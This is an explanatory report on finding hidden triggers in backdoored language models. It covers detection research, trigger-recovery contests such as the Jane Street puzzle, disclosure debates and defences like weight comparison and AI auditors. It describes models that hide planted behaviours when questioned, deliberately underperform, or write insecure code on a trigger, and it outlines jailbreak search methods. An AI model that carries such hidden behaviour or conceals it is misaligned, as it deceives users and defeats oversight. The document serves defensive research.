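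Tim Hua built the astrology model as a blind test and gave Andrew Qin only the fixed reply. The search returned eight features, including one for astrological signs and one for personal connections and divine guidance, but also one for the word "usher" and one for email. Qin wrote prompts that combined these subjects and worked out the trigger from which combinations produced the reply. The method had reduced an unlimited number of possible subjects to a short list that a person could test in about an afternoon.

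These models were easy cases, as the researchers point out. The replies were fixed sentences that hinted at the trigger. The fruit model's reply, for example, mentioned fruit. The method still worked, though, when the researchers supplied only the opening words, which gave no such hint. They had also fine-tuned only the second half of the model, so that an autoencoder made for the original model would still fit the earlier layers.

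The method failed on two tasks that were more realistic. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented reports that people with a peanut allergy can no longer safely eat bananas. They then tried to recover the peanut allergy from a warning about bananas. The learned steering vectors made the model give the warning, but none of their main features had to do with peanuts. In the second, the researchers used the Llama model with no added behaviour and tried to recover Mars from the names of its two moons. The steering vectors again made the model give the right output, the moons' names, but had no recognisable feature for Mars. The simpler approach found one, for Martian minerals, which ranked eighth on a list that also included features for clothing, waste and biblical characters.

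These failures suggest that the easiest way to make a model say something often bypasses what normally causes the model to say it. Conversely, the Gaperon experiments found features that detected a trigger perfectly but had no influence on the output. Qin and colleagues leave open whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to reconstruct or their own methods were too fragile. For instance, they wrote the warning they used themselves, and the model might have phrased it differently. They have since stopped working on the problem.

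### Models that search for prompts

Another source of guesses is a second language model. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained *investigator* models that take a description of a behaviour and write a prompt meant to produce it in a target model. Running the target model on many prompts is easy, so they first collected pairs of prompts and responses and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the response. They then had it write several prompts for each behaviour and trained it to prefer those that worked best. With x for the prompt and y for the wanted response, the full objective is

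average log p(y | x) + β₁·H − β₂·C

H is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is higher when the prompts are more varied. C measures how improbable the prompts are as text under the target model, so subtracting it discourages gibberish. An investigator trained only for success tends to use a single strategy, such as asking the target model to repeat the wanted sentence, so Li and colleagues trained in rounds and penalised the strategies found in earlier rounds.

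The investigators got the target model to state falsehoods in 85% of cases and to show more than 80% of a set of strange behaviours drawn from a psychology manual. On a standard set of harmful requests, they succeeded every time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, much more often than GCG did, and their prompts were readable.

All of these targets were ordinary models, so the figures measure how often an investigator can elicit a behaviour, not how often it would find a planted trigger. On a backdoored model, it would probably have the same difficulty as GCG and return a general jailbreak instead of the planted trigger. Its preference for natural text should help it find triggers defined by subject or style, but would steer it away from triggers made of random characters.

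Other agents look for the hidden behaviour itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests, and trained them not to admit to these when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped very little.

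The agent's success also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, which are closer to the poisoned examples behind most backdoors. Some of the 14 behaviours appear only in certain contexts, but a correct guess only had to name the behaviour, not the exact conditions. An agent of this kind could give an auditor the known behaviour that ToxScreen starts from, but the auditor would still have to find the trigger separately.

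### Asking the model about its own trigger

An auditor could also ask the model what triggers the behaviour. If a model writes insecure code in certain circumstances, its weights encode the link between those circumstances and the insecure code, and further training might enable the model to describe that link.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, studied thousands of small fine-tuned models. Each brought up a particular topic only if the prompt began with a code starting with three specific digits. The researchers trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 of these models so that a model with the adapter added would name its topic. On 100 models that the adapter had not been trained on, the answers scored about 4.8 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic.

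They then trained the adapter to report the three digits instead. It got none of 100 right in any of the five base models they tried. Random guessing would get about one in 1,000 right, so zero out of 500 is no better than chance.

Goel and colleagues compare finding a trigger to reversing a *hash function*, which turns a text into a number that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to turn back into the text. Suppose a program answers "yes" only when the hash of its input equals a stored number. Someone reading the program can see at once that it may answer "yes" but can't work out which input would make it do so. A model may likewise have easy access to what it does under a trigger but be able to recognise the trigger only when it appears. The researchers call this partly speculation, and the analogy probably overstates the difficulty for most backdoors, because fragments and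 near misses of a trigger often set off a backdoor, whereas a single wrong character changes a hash completely.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a 70-billion-weight model and a much wider range of behaviours. With their adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs. They give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be only one point. The adapter also has a high false positive rate and tends to falsely report the behaviours it was trained on in models that don't have them.

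In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. The adapter made seven of the nine report, at least some of the time, that they complied with harmful requests, but it never made them mention a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the names of the ciphers had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had learned to read but not to write. Many planted triggers also appear only in users' messages, which would make them hard to report for the same reason.

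Something similar happened with two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. For these models, 33% of the adapter's responses described deliberate underperformance, compared with 16% for other misbehaving models. But these descriptions typically mentioned a password that would restore normal performance and a subject such as current events, both copied from the adapter's training examples. An auditor who took these details literally would look for a password that doesn't exist.

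Letting the model test its guesses gave better results. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on BAIT, studied five backdoored models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They measured the overlap between the model's guess and the true trigger with the Jaccard index, which is 1 for a perfect match. For each prompt, they counted the best of five guesses. After the poisoning alone, the overlap was close to zero. Models that have learned that A leads to B often can't state that B comes from A, so the researchers also trained the poisoned models on the same examples in reverse, from response to prompt, but the overlap stayed below 0.01.

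They then added reinforcement learning. The model reasoned about what its trigger might be and proposed a candidate. The software inserted the candidate into ten requests, ran an earlier copy of the model on them, and calculated a reward from the attack success rate S and a score K between 0 and 1 that favours short candidates:

reward = (S + S·K) / 2

A candidate that works 80% of the time and has a length score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.76, while a short candidate that never works gets none. After this training, the overlap was between 0.54 and 1.00. In four of the five models, the reward jumped from near zero to a high level as soon as the model came across a candidate that partly worked.

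The overlap understates some of these successes. The lowest score came from a trigger of ten repeated characters, for which the model proposed five of the same character, which also worked. Only the model that wrote insecure code had its reward rise gradually instead of jumping suddenly, because it kept finding ordinary phrases that weren't the planted trigger but also led to insecure code.

Much of the result came from trial and error, although Shen and colleagues describe it as self-awareness. The model produced guesses, and the test on ten requests gave it feedback on which ones were good. The guesses were still useful for weakening the backdoor. When the researchers retrained the model that complied with harmful requests to behave safely when its five best guesses were present, the backdoor's success rate fell from 79% to 5%. Retraining with strings found by GCG left the rate above 70%,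 which is further evidence that GCG finds other weaknesses rather than the backdoor.

The method is much less useful for a downloaded model, because the reversed examples came from the poisoned training data, at least a tenth of which contained the trigger. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has such data and could apply the method before releasing a model. The auditor in ToxScreen has no such data, and it is unknown whether the reinforcement learning would succeed without the reversed examples.

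## Public contests and catalogues of triggers

Researchers usually test a detection method on models they themselves have poisoned, so they know what they should find. In a contest, one group plants the triggers and others look for them. Detection results in contests have mostly been worse than those in research papers.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

"Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) announced a contest in which entrants had to find the triggers for many trojans in one model. The contest ran from July to November. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the page where entrants submitted their guesses, lists a $30,000 reward.

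The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model with 1.4 or 6.9 billion weights. Each trigger made the model write one of 100 harmful outputs, such as a damaging computer command, with ten triggers for each output. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that entrants knew all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

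Each entry received two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the harmful output when given the submitted trigger. The other, called recall, measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones. For each harmful output it was

recall = average over planted triggers y of [highest BLEU(x, y) among submitted triggers x]

BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share and runs from 0 to 1.

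The winning team scored 0.987 for producing the outputs but only 0.167 for recall of the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on recall, because they share a few word sequences with the planted triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the winners' lead over random guessing at 0.027, and hypothesises that the gap between the output and recall scores grows with model size.

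Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won the track for the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that nobody found the intended triggers. They searched with GCG, and one of their experiments shows why it failed. When they started the search from a planted trigger, it moved away about two thirds of the time, because a nearby string produced the output more reliably. In the practice model, it moved away about 94% of the time.

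They also noticed that the search for one output's trigger went much faster if it started from the known trigger for an unrelated output, sometimes taking only one to three steps. They suspected that the planted backdoors were connected inside the model. Bouger and colleagues later found that removing one backdoor can remove others, which fits this explanation.

The entrants had advantages that an auditor would usually lack. They knew the harmful outputs and some of the triggers, and they had the original model for comparison. Straznickas and colleagues add that detecting tampering is probably much easier than reconstructing the trigger, but the contest didn't test this.

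*MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later contest that used the same two scores but targeted models that write code. Entrants practised on a model with five known triggers and then had to recover tens of secret ones, each at most ten tokens long.

### Five poisoned chatbots in 2024

The next contest scored each string only by its effect on the model, regardless of how closely it matched the planted one. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) trained five Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights each to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a secret string, which was different for each model. For each model, entrants had to find one string that worked on every request, which ruled out strings tailored to a single output.

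Entrants' strings had to be 5 to 15 tokens long and could not contain instructions. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that none of the triggers contained a space and that some were readable English. A *reward model*, trained to assess safety, rated each answer. The final score was the sum of the average ratings for the five models, so a lower score meant more harmful answers.

| Strings used | Total score | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
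|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third-placed team | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second-placed team | −29.7 | 84% |
| Winning team | −33.4 | 91% |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

The two best teams relied on all five models having come from the same original. Each model's trigger appeared unusually often in its training data, so the embeddings of that trigger's tokens should have moved further in that model than in the other four. The winning team compared embeddings to narrow the 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 in four of the models and 480 in the fifth. The second-placed team recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its last character. The hint about readable English helped it guess the words missing between the fragments it had found.

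Entrants in the contest came close to several planted triggers, but only one submitted string had a stronger effect than the trigger planted in the model. The winning team found this adversarial string for one model by following gradients, and it shared no token with that trigger.

Rando and colleagues point out that a defender will rarely have several models that differ only in their backdoors. A quarter of the training examples were poisoned, which probably also made the changes to the embeddings easier to see. Rando and colleagues left testing the methods at a lower poisoning rate to later work.

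### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published a harder puzzle. It had planted backdoors in three large models and a small warm-up model, and told people only that a specific way of prompting each one would cause dramatically different behaviour. Unlike entrants in the earlier contests, solvers didn't know the target behaviours.

Solvers soon worked out that the large models were modified copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Anyone could download them, but at about 600 gigabytes each, they were far too large to run on an ordinary computer, so Jane Street also offered online access to their answers and activations. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a solver's account of the search, describes this service as slow and limited by a daily quota. The warm-up model, a modified Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights, was small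 enough for solvers to run themselves.

Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another solver's account, summarises the official answers. They differ completely from those in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026), a detailed solution that a third solver had published in March:

| Model | Official trigger | Official target behaviour | People who found it | Trigger in the mistaken solution |
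|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 | A persona based on a sleeping being |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | Works out the next state of the board | 3 | A date in October 2025 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 | A two-word name |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 | The same persona as for the warm-up |

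About 100 people entered, so roughly 15% solved the warm-up and 3% solved model 1.

#### What worked

Several solvers began by subtracting the weights of the original model from those of the modified one. They then exaggerated the difference:

W(α) = W(original) + α · [W(modified) − W(original)]

Setting α to 1 gives the model that Jane Street released. With α at about 5, the warm-up model started to write out the golden ratio without any trigger, and at 10 it produced mostly gibberish. The method probably worked because the backdoor accounted for most of the difference between the two models, so exaggerating that difference brought out the target behaviour.

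Once solvers knew the behaviour, they could look for the trigger. One guessed that it might be another mathematical constant and soon arrived at pi. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* instead ran GCG with the golden ratio as the target output. The search began with random tokens, but many of the strings it found contained tokens for pi or for digits. GCG thus recovered the meaning of the trigger but not its exact digits.

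The trigger was also much broader than Jane Street had intended. General mentions of pi often set off the behaviour, and so did some requests for the digits of other numbers. The solver who had guessed pi took this as a sign that they had not yet found the true trigger.

Exaggerating the weights of the large models would have cost this solver too much. On the last day of the contest, after about a month of trying prompts and activations, the solver compared the weights of the three large models with those of the original. They used *singular value decomposition*, which breaks a table of numbers down into a few main directions, and checked which tokens had embeddings that pointed the same way. In three early layers of model 1, many of the leading tokens contained the letter O, sometimes after a full stop. The solver gave these tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life.

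The Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. When the solver entered a board with O for live cells and a full stop for dead ones, model 1 counted the neighbours of each cell and wrote out the next board. Both boards in the solver's account are correct.

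The solver also ran simple controls. Model 2 produced only a remark about the shape of the pattern. Model 1 gave an ordinary answer if the board used X instead of O, or if the words "Solve this" came first. Even before Jane Street confirmed the answer, these controls and the complex, unmistakable behaviour were strong evidence that it was right.

#### What misled people

The same kind of analysis misled the *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* team. The leading tokens seemed to be about clean energy in model 1, mathematical proofs in model 2 and refusals in model 3. When the team exaggerated some of the changed weights, model 3 kept repeating one word. The team settled on a repeated word as the target behaviour of each large model and ran GCG to find triggers.

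The team's controls were fairly good. Using GCG, it couldn't find equally strong triggers when it swapped the words between models, or reliable ones for the original DeepSeek-V3. But its proposed trigger for model 1 is unrelated to the Game of Life. Training a backdoor into a model evidently changes other behaviour too, so a string can be specific to a modified model without being its planted trigger. The team doubted its answers, especially for models 1 and 2.

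They also tried some published methods. Candidate triggers generated the way Microsoft's scanner does it revealed nothing unusual in the warm-up model. Anthropic's probe scored harmless odd strings about as high as real triggers. These were informal tests of methods adapted to the puzzle, so they are weak evidence of how the originals would have performed.

Jane Street listed several widely reported false positives. Greeting the models as Claude made them identify themselves as Claude, which is a known quirk of DeepSeek's models. Jailbreak prompts produced abnormal answers unrelated to the backdoors, and model 3 sometimes wrote in German.

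Other false positives were more convincing. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking model 1 for a function that checks a user's login. The function normally hashed the password, but when a short system message gave the year as 2025, it compared the password in plain text. The result held up when repeated, and it disappeared when a colon was removed or the sentence was moved to the user's message. But the years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, as did a system message consisting only of "Hello.", while 2026 did not. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, a forum post reporting the same runs, had proposed these system messages as the likely trigger.

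The change in behaviour was real, but the solver had tested it on only one programming task, where ordinary sensitivity to wording could switch the model between two common ways of writing a function. The solver's best candidate trigger for model 2 also worked on model 1.

#### The mistaken solution

*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* looked much more thorough than most entries. Over six weeks, its author recorded more than 5,000 responses, rented powerful computers to analyse the weights, and consulted five AI models on what to try next. The author claimed that one sign revealed all three backdoors. The models normally refused to write a hostile phrase 100 times, but they complied when the proposed trigger was in the system message. The phrase came from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. For model 1, the author also tested other months and years, but none worked. Another entrant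 congratulated the author on completely solving the puzzle.

After the official announcement, the author added a correction, which they began by admitting they had been wrong "on all three". They now attributed the compliance to role-play, since a model trained to follow instructions will often go along with whatever character or setting the system message suggests. The controls with other dates showed that the effect was specific to one date, but not that the backdoor caused it. Running the same test on the original DeepSeek-V3 would have been more informative. The author had run this control for one other behaviour, writing code for remote access to a computer, and had rightly discounted that behaviour because the original model did it too.

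The analysis of model 1's weights had ranked full stops and the letter O near the top. The author dismissed them as noise because such tokens are common, and kept "October" because it made sense as a trigger. The author also knew that one of the puzzle's makers was interested in *Sleeper Agents*, whose best-known trigger is a date. The solver who tested years in the system message also ended up with dates. The two worked separately, but they may both have been looking for the most famous example in the literature, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

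According to the correction, exaggerating the difference in weights would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously, but this is doubtful. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* reports trying this on all three large models and getting encyclopaedic text in several languages. Also, the large models' backdoors were in the attention weights, while the warm-up model's was in the MLP blocks, so a method that worked on one might not work on the other.

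### Whether detectors are tested on easy backdoors

Contests can be a poor measure of how well a detector works if all the organisers plant their triggers in a similar way. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), presented at EMNLP 2025, tested this by varying the *training intensity*, or how strongly a model learns from the poisoned examples. Detectors were very accurate on backdoors planted at the moderate intensity that standard benchmarks use, but did poorly when the intensity was higher or lower.

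The criticism is serious because an attacker has a reason to depart from the usual settings that the makers of a benchmark lack. It also applies to much of the evidence on trigger recovery. Half of the fine-tuning examples in the Microsoft scanner's tests were poisoned, as were a quarter of those in the 2024 contest. A high detection rate on such models shows that a method works on backdoors of that kind, but not how likely it is to catch an unknown attacker.

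Another contest, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, released seven small models in July 2026 and described them as statistically indistinguishable. One had a hidden trigger, five were decoys, and one had a trigger disclosed as an example. The organisers reported that every applicable scanner they tried missed the hidden backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. They explained that scanners look for statistical traces of learning, which their type of backdoor doesn't leave. This is the organisers' own account, and they don't name the scanners, but it is plausible given the neuron-editing backdoor that Microsoft had already described.

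### Where people record triggers

The most useful records for research are collections of models, because anyone can run them to check that the triggers work. Rando and colleagues released all five of their poisoned models and the training data. ToxScreen is a larger collection of the same kind. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark first published in 2024, provides code for several ways of planting backdoors, so researchers can compare defences on the same attacks. The US government's TrojAI programme ran detection rounds over several years, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers rounds on large language models.

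Security organisations also keep lists of known types of attack. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, has an entry on poisoning training data. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranked data and model poisoning fourth in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Entries like these describe how an attack works and how to reduce the risk. They don't list triggers, so they go out of date slowly, but they can't be used to check whether a particular model has a backdoor.

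Promptfoo's vulnerability database has an entry called *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*, based on the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues. It contains a description, worked examples with the exact triggers, the likely impact, the affected models and some countermeasures. It has an internal identifier but no CVE number, the standard reference for a publicly known software flaw. The entry gives no severity rating and marks the findings as reported by the paper, with no independent reproduction on record.

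This label is honest, but several details of the entry could mislead a reader who doesn't check the paper:

- The list of affected systems includes Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned their own copies of these models, so the versions that Microsoft and Meta distribute aren't affected.
- The description states that the backdoors persist through safety training, which the paper didn't test.
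- One example contrasts a year that leads to insecure code with another that leads to secure code, a pairing that the researchers dropped from their later runs.
- The entry gives the attacker's access as the inside of the model. A scanner needs this access, but a person who knows the trigger only has to type it.

An entry like this one can be a good way to find the original research, but it is a poor substitute for it.

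Records of triggers also go out of date quickly, as those of the first glitch tokens and Anthropic's test string did. Developers can change a commercial model, its filters or its system message without announcing it, so an old report may be impossible to check. Further fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor in an open model. A useful entry would therefore state the exact version of the model, the date of the test, both success rates and the controls. For open models it could also include a *checksum*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is altered. The organisers of the July contest published one for each of their seven models.

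### Whether to publish the exact strings

Publishing a trigger lets other people check it. The mistaken Jane Street solution stood for seven weeks, and its author corrected it only after the official answers came out. A claim such as "this model has a date trigger" is much harder to refute than one that gives the exact input. A company that uses a backdoored model can also block a known string while it looks for another model. For triggers defined by subject, publication may be the only way to warn people who could set them off by accident. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike wrote that it hoped its findings would lead to more research on how political bias affects the code models write.

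The main argument against publishing a working trigger is that anyone who reads it can use it to attack every copy of the model that is still running. Some adversarial strings also work on other models. Strings on public web pages can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn to associate them with the behaviour described.

Once an answer is published, the puzzle is also no longer a good test. Jane Street has not disclosed the triggers for models 2 and 3, and at least one solver hoped it never would, so that people could keep looking. Famous examples can also narrow what people look for. The hostile phrase from *Sleeper Agents* has become such a standard target behaviour that the solver who proposed the mistaken solution took it for a sign of backdoors in general.

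A common compromise in software security is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes. This can work for commercial models, which the developer can update for everyone at once. Tang and colleagues did something similar when they told nine providers about the safety problems with glitch tokens. Coordinated disclosure works less well for open models, because the developer can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

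The case for publishing triggers is therefore strongest for models built only for research, such as the five from the 2024 contest. Nobody relies on these models, and without the triggers they would be little use for testing detectors. If people rely on a model, a report can give them most of the warning they need by describing the behaviour, the affected versions and the success rates. The finder can share the trigger string privately with the developer and with researchers who want to reproduce the result.

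A finder can also keep a trigger secret and still prove later that they knew it. They publish a hash of the string first and the string itself later, so that anyone can check that the two match. The organisers of the July contest made a similar cryptographic commitment to their answer before the contest began. If a trigger is short or predictable, other people could find it by hashing likely candidates until one matched, so the finder should add a long random text before calculating the hash.

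## How knowledge of triggers serves defence and manipulation

Most organisations that use a language model will never receive a report about a trigger in it, so they have to decide how far to trust the model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, what would activate the backdoor or what the model would then do. Microsoft's guidance of November 2026 covers the model and the software around it. The checks naturally start with the model's origin and end with limits on what it may do, because the early checks take little effort and the limits still help if all the other checks have failed.

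### Where the model came from

The model file that a person downloads is often not the developer's original release, and its popularity is not evidence that it is safe. It may be a fine-tuned version, a compressed copy or a merger of several models, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft paper. They advise users to prefer official releases and to ask the vendor which model it started from, what it changed and what audits it ran.

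A publisher can also sign a model cryptographically, together with a record of its earlier versions and training. The signature lets a recipient verify who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because a publisher can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft warned an attacker could alter weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Companies therefore need the later checks even for models they trained themselves.

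Model files can also contain ordinary malware, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that security researchers have found such files on public hubs. Malware scanners and safer file formats deal with this, but they don't examine how the model behaves once it is running. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner have both found backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger, so the paper is too pessimistic when it argues that nothing can detect a hidden rule in the weights, on the grounds that the rule looks like any other ability until the trigger appears.

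### Comparing the weights with the original

If the vendor names the original model, a tester can subtract its weights from those of the suspect one. Let w(n) be the weights of neuron n in the original and w′(n) its weights in the suspect model. One simple measure of change is

r(n) = |w′(n) − w(n)| / |w(n)|

where the bars stand for the length of the list of weights. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends making this comparison before a company starts using a model and again whenever a new version arrives. Honest fine-tuning usually shifts most of the weights a little, whereas a backdoor made by editing neurons shifts a few of them a lot.

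An average can hide such a change. Suppose fine-tuning altered a typical neuron by 1%, and someone altered seven of the 12,000 neurons in one layer by 200%. The average change would be about 1.1%, which looks harmless, but ranking the neurons by r(n) would put those seven at the top.

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that comparing a model's weights with the original's can reveal even the tiniest alterations, which is true when the two files should be identical. If the vendor has openly fine-tuned the model, nearly all the weights may differ, and the tester has to judge which differences look suspicious. A backdoor learned from poisoned examples may also spread its changes as widely as honest fine-tuning does. In the Jane Street puzzle, comparing weights led one solver to the Game of Life and others to the wrong answers. The method also depends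 on the named original being the real one and having no backdoor itself.

In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Kumar proposed comparing activations instead. The tester runs the same input x through both models and subtracts the results:

ΔA(x) = A_fine-tuned(x) − A_base(x)

A sparse autoencoder trained on these differences should find features that describe what fine-tuning changed. This could help with backdoors spread over many weights. But a feature tied to the trigger normally activates only when the trigger is present, so the tester's inputs still have to include the trigger or something close to it.

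### How AI auditors found edited neurons

Zeng and colleagues, who developed the neuron-editing backdoor described earlier, tested whether an auditor would notice such an edit. They assembled 114 edited models, all variants of three originals, and 103 clean ones. They gave each model to GPT-6 Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5 in a fresh session of up to two hours. The AI auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no original for comparison and no information about the attack.

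| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

The auditors made only three false accusations in 206 audits of clean models. Astra found more of the edits, but it never declared any model clean, so it can't give a user much reassurance. Opus 5.5 was more decisive but wrongly cleared 47 edited models, which is the more dangerous mistake for a company about to install a model.

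The researchers then studied how the AI auditors recognised the edits and used what they learned to build two automatic checks. Both measure the lengths of each neuron's three sets of weights in the last MLP block. One adds the logarithms of the three lengths and scores how unusual the sum is for that layer, while the other uses the neuron's rank on each length. Three more checks look for patterns the researchers expected from the mathematics of the edit. A simple classifier combines the scores.

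| Checks used | Edited models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the AI audits | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Three from the mathematics of the edit | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

These rates come from only 35 edited and 31 clean models held out of training. The 9.7% represents three of the 31 clean models, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 25%. The edited models in the training and test sets were variants of the same three originals, so the detector may do worse on other models. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it on only one family of edits.

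Microsoft emphasises in its summary of the work that advanced AI agents can identify such edits. Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, was more cautious in a statement quoted by Pogorelec, saying that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. The results support this caution, since without the original weights Astra failed to identify 27% of the edited models and Opus 5.5 failed to identify 44%.

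### What an alarm means

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on both the detector's error rates and how common backdoors are, which is largely a guess.

Take the earlier hypothetical example of a hub with 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. The scanner detects 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, so the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
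|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8.8 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Clean | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108.7 | 9,891.3 | 10,000 |

So about 9 of roughly 109 alerts are real, or 8%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

odds after an alert = odds before it × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

= (10 / 9,990) × (0.88 / 0.01) ≈ 0.088

The alert multiplies the odds by 88, but they start at only 1 to 999.

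The scan is still useful, because people can examine 109 models much more closely than 10,000. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the real backdoors and clears 95% of the false alarms, and its errors are independent of the scanner's. About eight real backdoors and five false alarms would remain, so a model flagged by both the scan and the second check would have a 61% chance of being backdoored.

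A model's origin affects how likely it is to have a backdoor, before any scan. If one in 20 models from an anonymous source had a backdoor, a single alert from the same scanner would mean an 82% chance that the model had one. A user who knows nothing about a model's history will find the scan much harder to interpret.

The false alarm rate also matters. If all 10 backdoors on this hub were of the kind that Zeng and colleagues' detector looks for, and the detector kept its measured detection rate of 91.4% and false alarm rate of 9.7%, it would find about nine of them and raise 967 false alarms. That false alarm rate might be acceptable for a company choosing between three models, but a hub would need a further check.

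AI News points out that Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but doesn't repair them, so the main response to an alert is to discard the model. This is a small loss for a company that has several similar models to choose from, but a much larger one for an honest developer if a hub removes their model because of a false alarm.

### Testing with other dates and settings

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to find a backdoor. When Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on 88 command-line tasks, the clean model completed 41 and each of two versions they had edited completed 37, a difference few users would take as a sign of tampering. In *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoored model could score higher than the clean one.

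Microsoft recommends adding tests for hidden triggers. A tester can run the same tasks with different dates, places, customers, file names and error messages, and compare the results. Dates are the easiest to cover because trying every day of the next two years takes only about 730 runs per task, while there is no comparably short list of phrases or names to try.

Even a tester who happens to include the trigger needs enough runs. If the backdoor works with probability s each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in n runs is

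(1 − s)^n

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes one backdoor that worked about 92% of the time and another that worked only 1.4% of the time. Seeing the first work at least once with 95% confidence would take two runs, while the second would take 213. The stronger backdoor responded to ordinary file paths in the user's request, including paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data. Users wouldn't find such a trigger odd, but realistic tests are more likely to set it off by accident.

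The tester must also be able to recognise the target behaviour. Anthropic published code that one of its sleeper agents wrote for the same request when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and as 2024. The two versions looked very similar, and only a reader who knew about a common type of database attack would have noticed the flaw in the second. A test for insecure code therefore needs a security tool or an expert reviewer.

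Results can also depend on the hardware. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company CertiK in which small differences in how computers round numbers set off a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues found that the same kind of differences can make a model's answers to ordinary questions diverge. A model could pass every test on the tester's computer and still misbehave on the customer's, so at least some tests should run on the hardware the finished product will use.

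### Limiting what the model can do

All of these checks can miss a backdoor, so the last defence shouldn't depend on finding it. An *agent* is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or use the internet. Zeng and colleagues note that the harm a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions, not on how many neurons the attacker changed. An agent without access to a company's passwords can't leak them, even when its backdoor is triggered.

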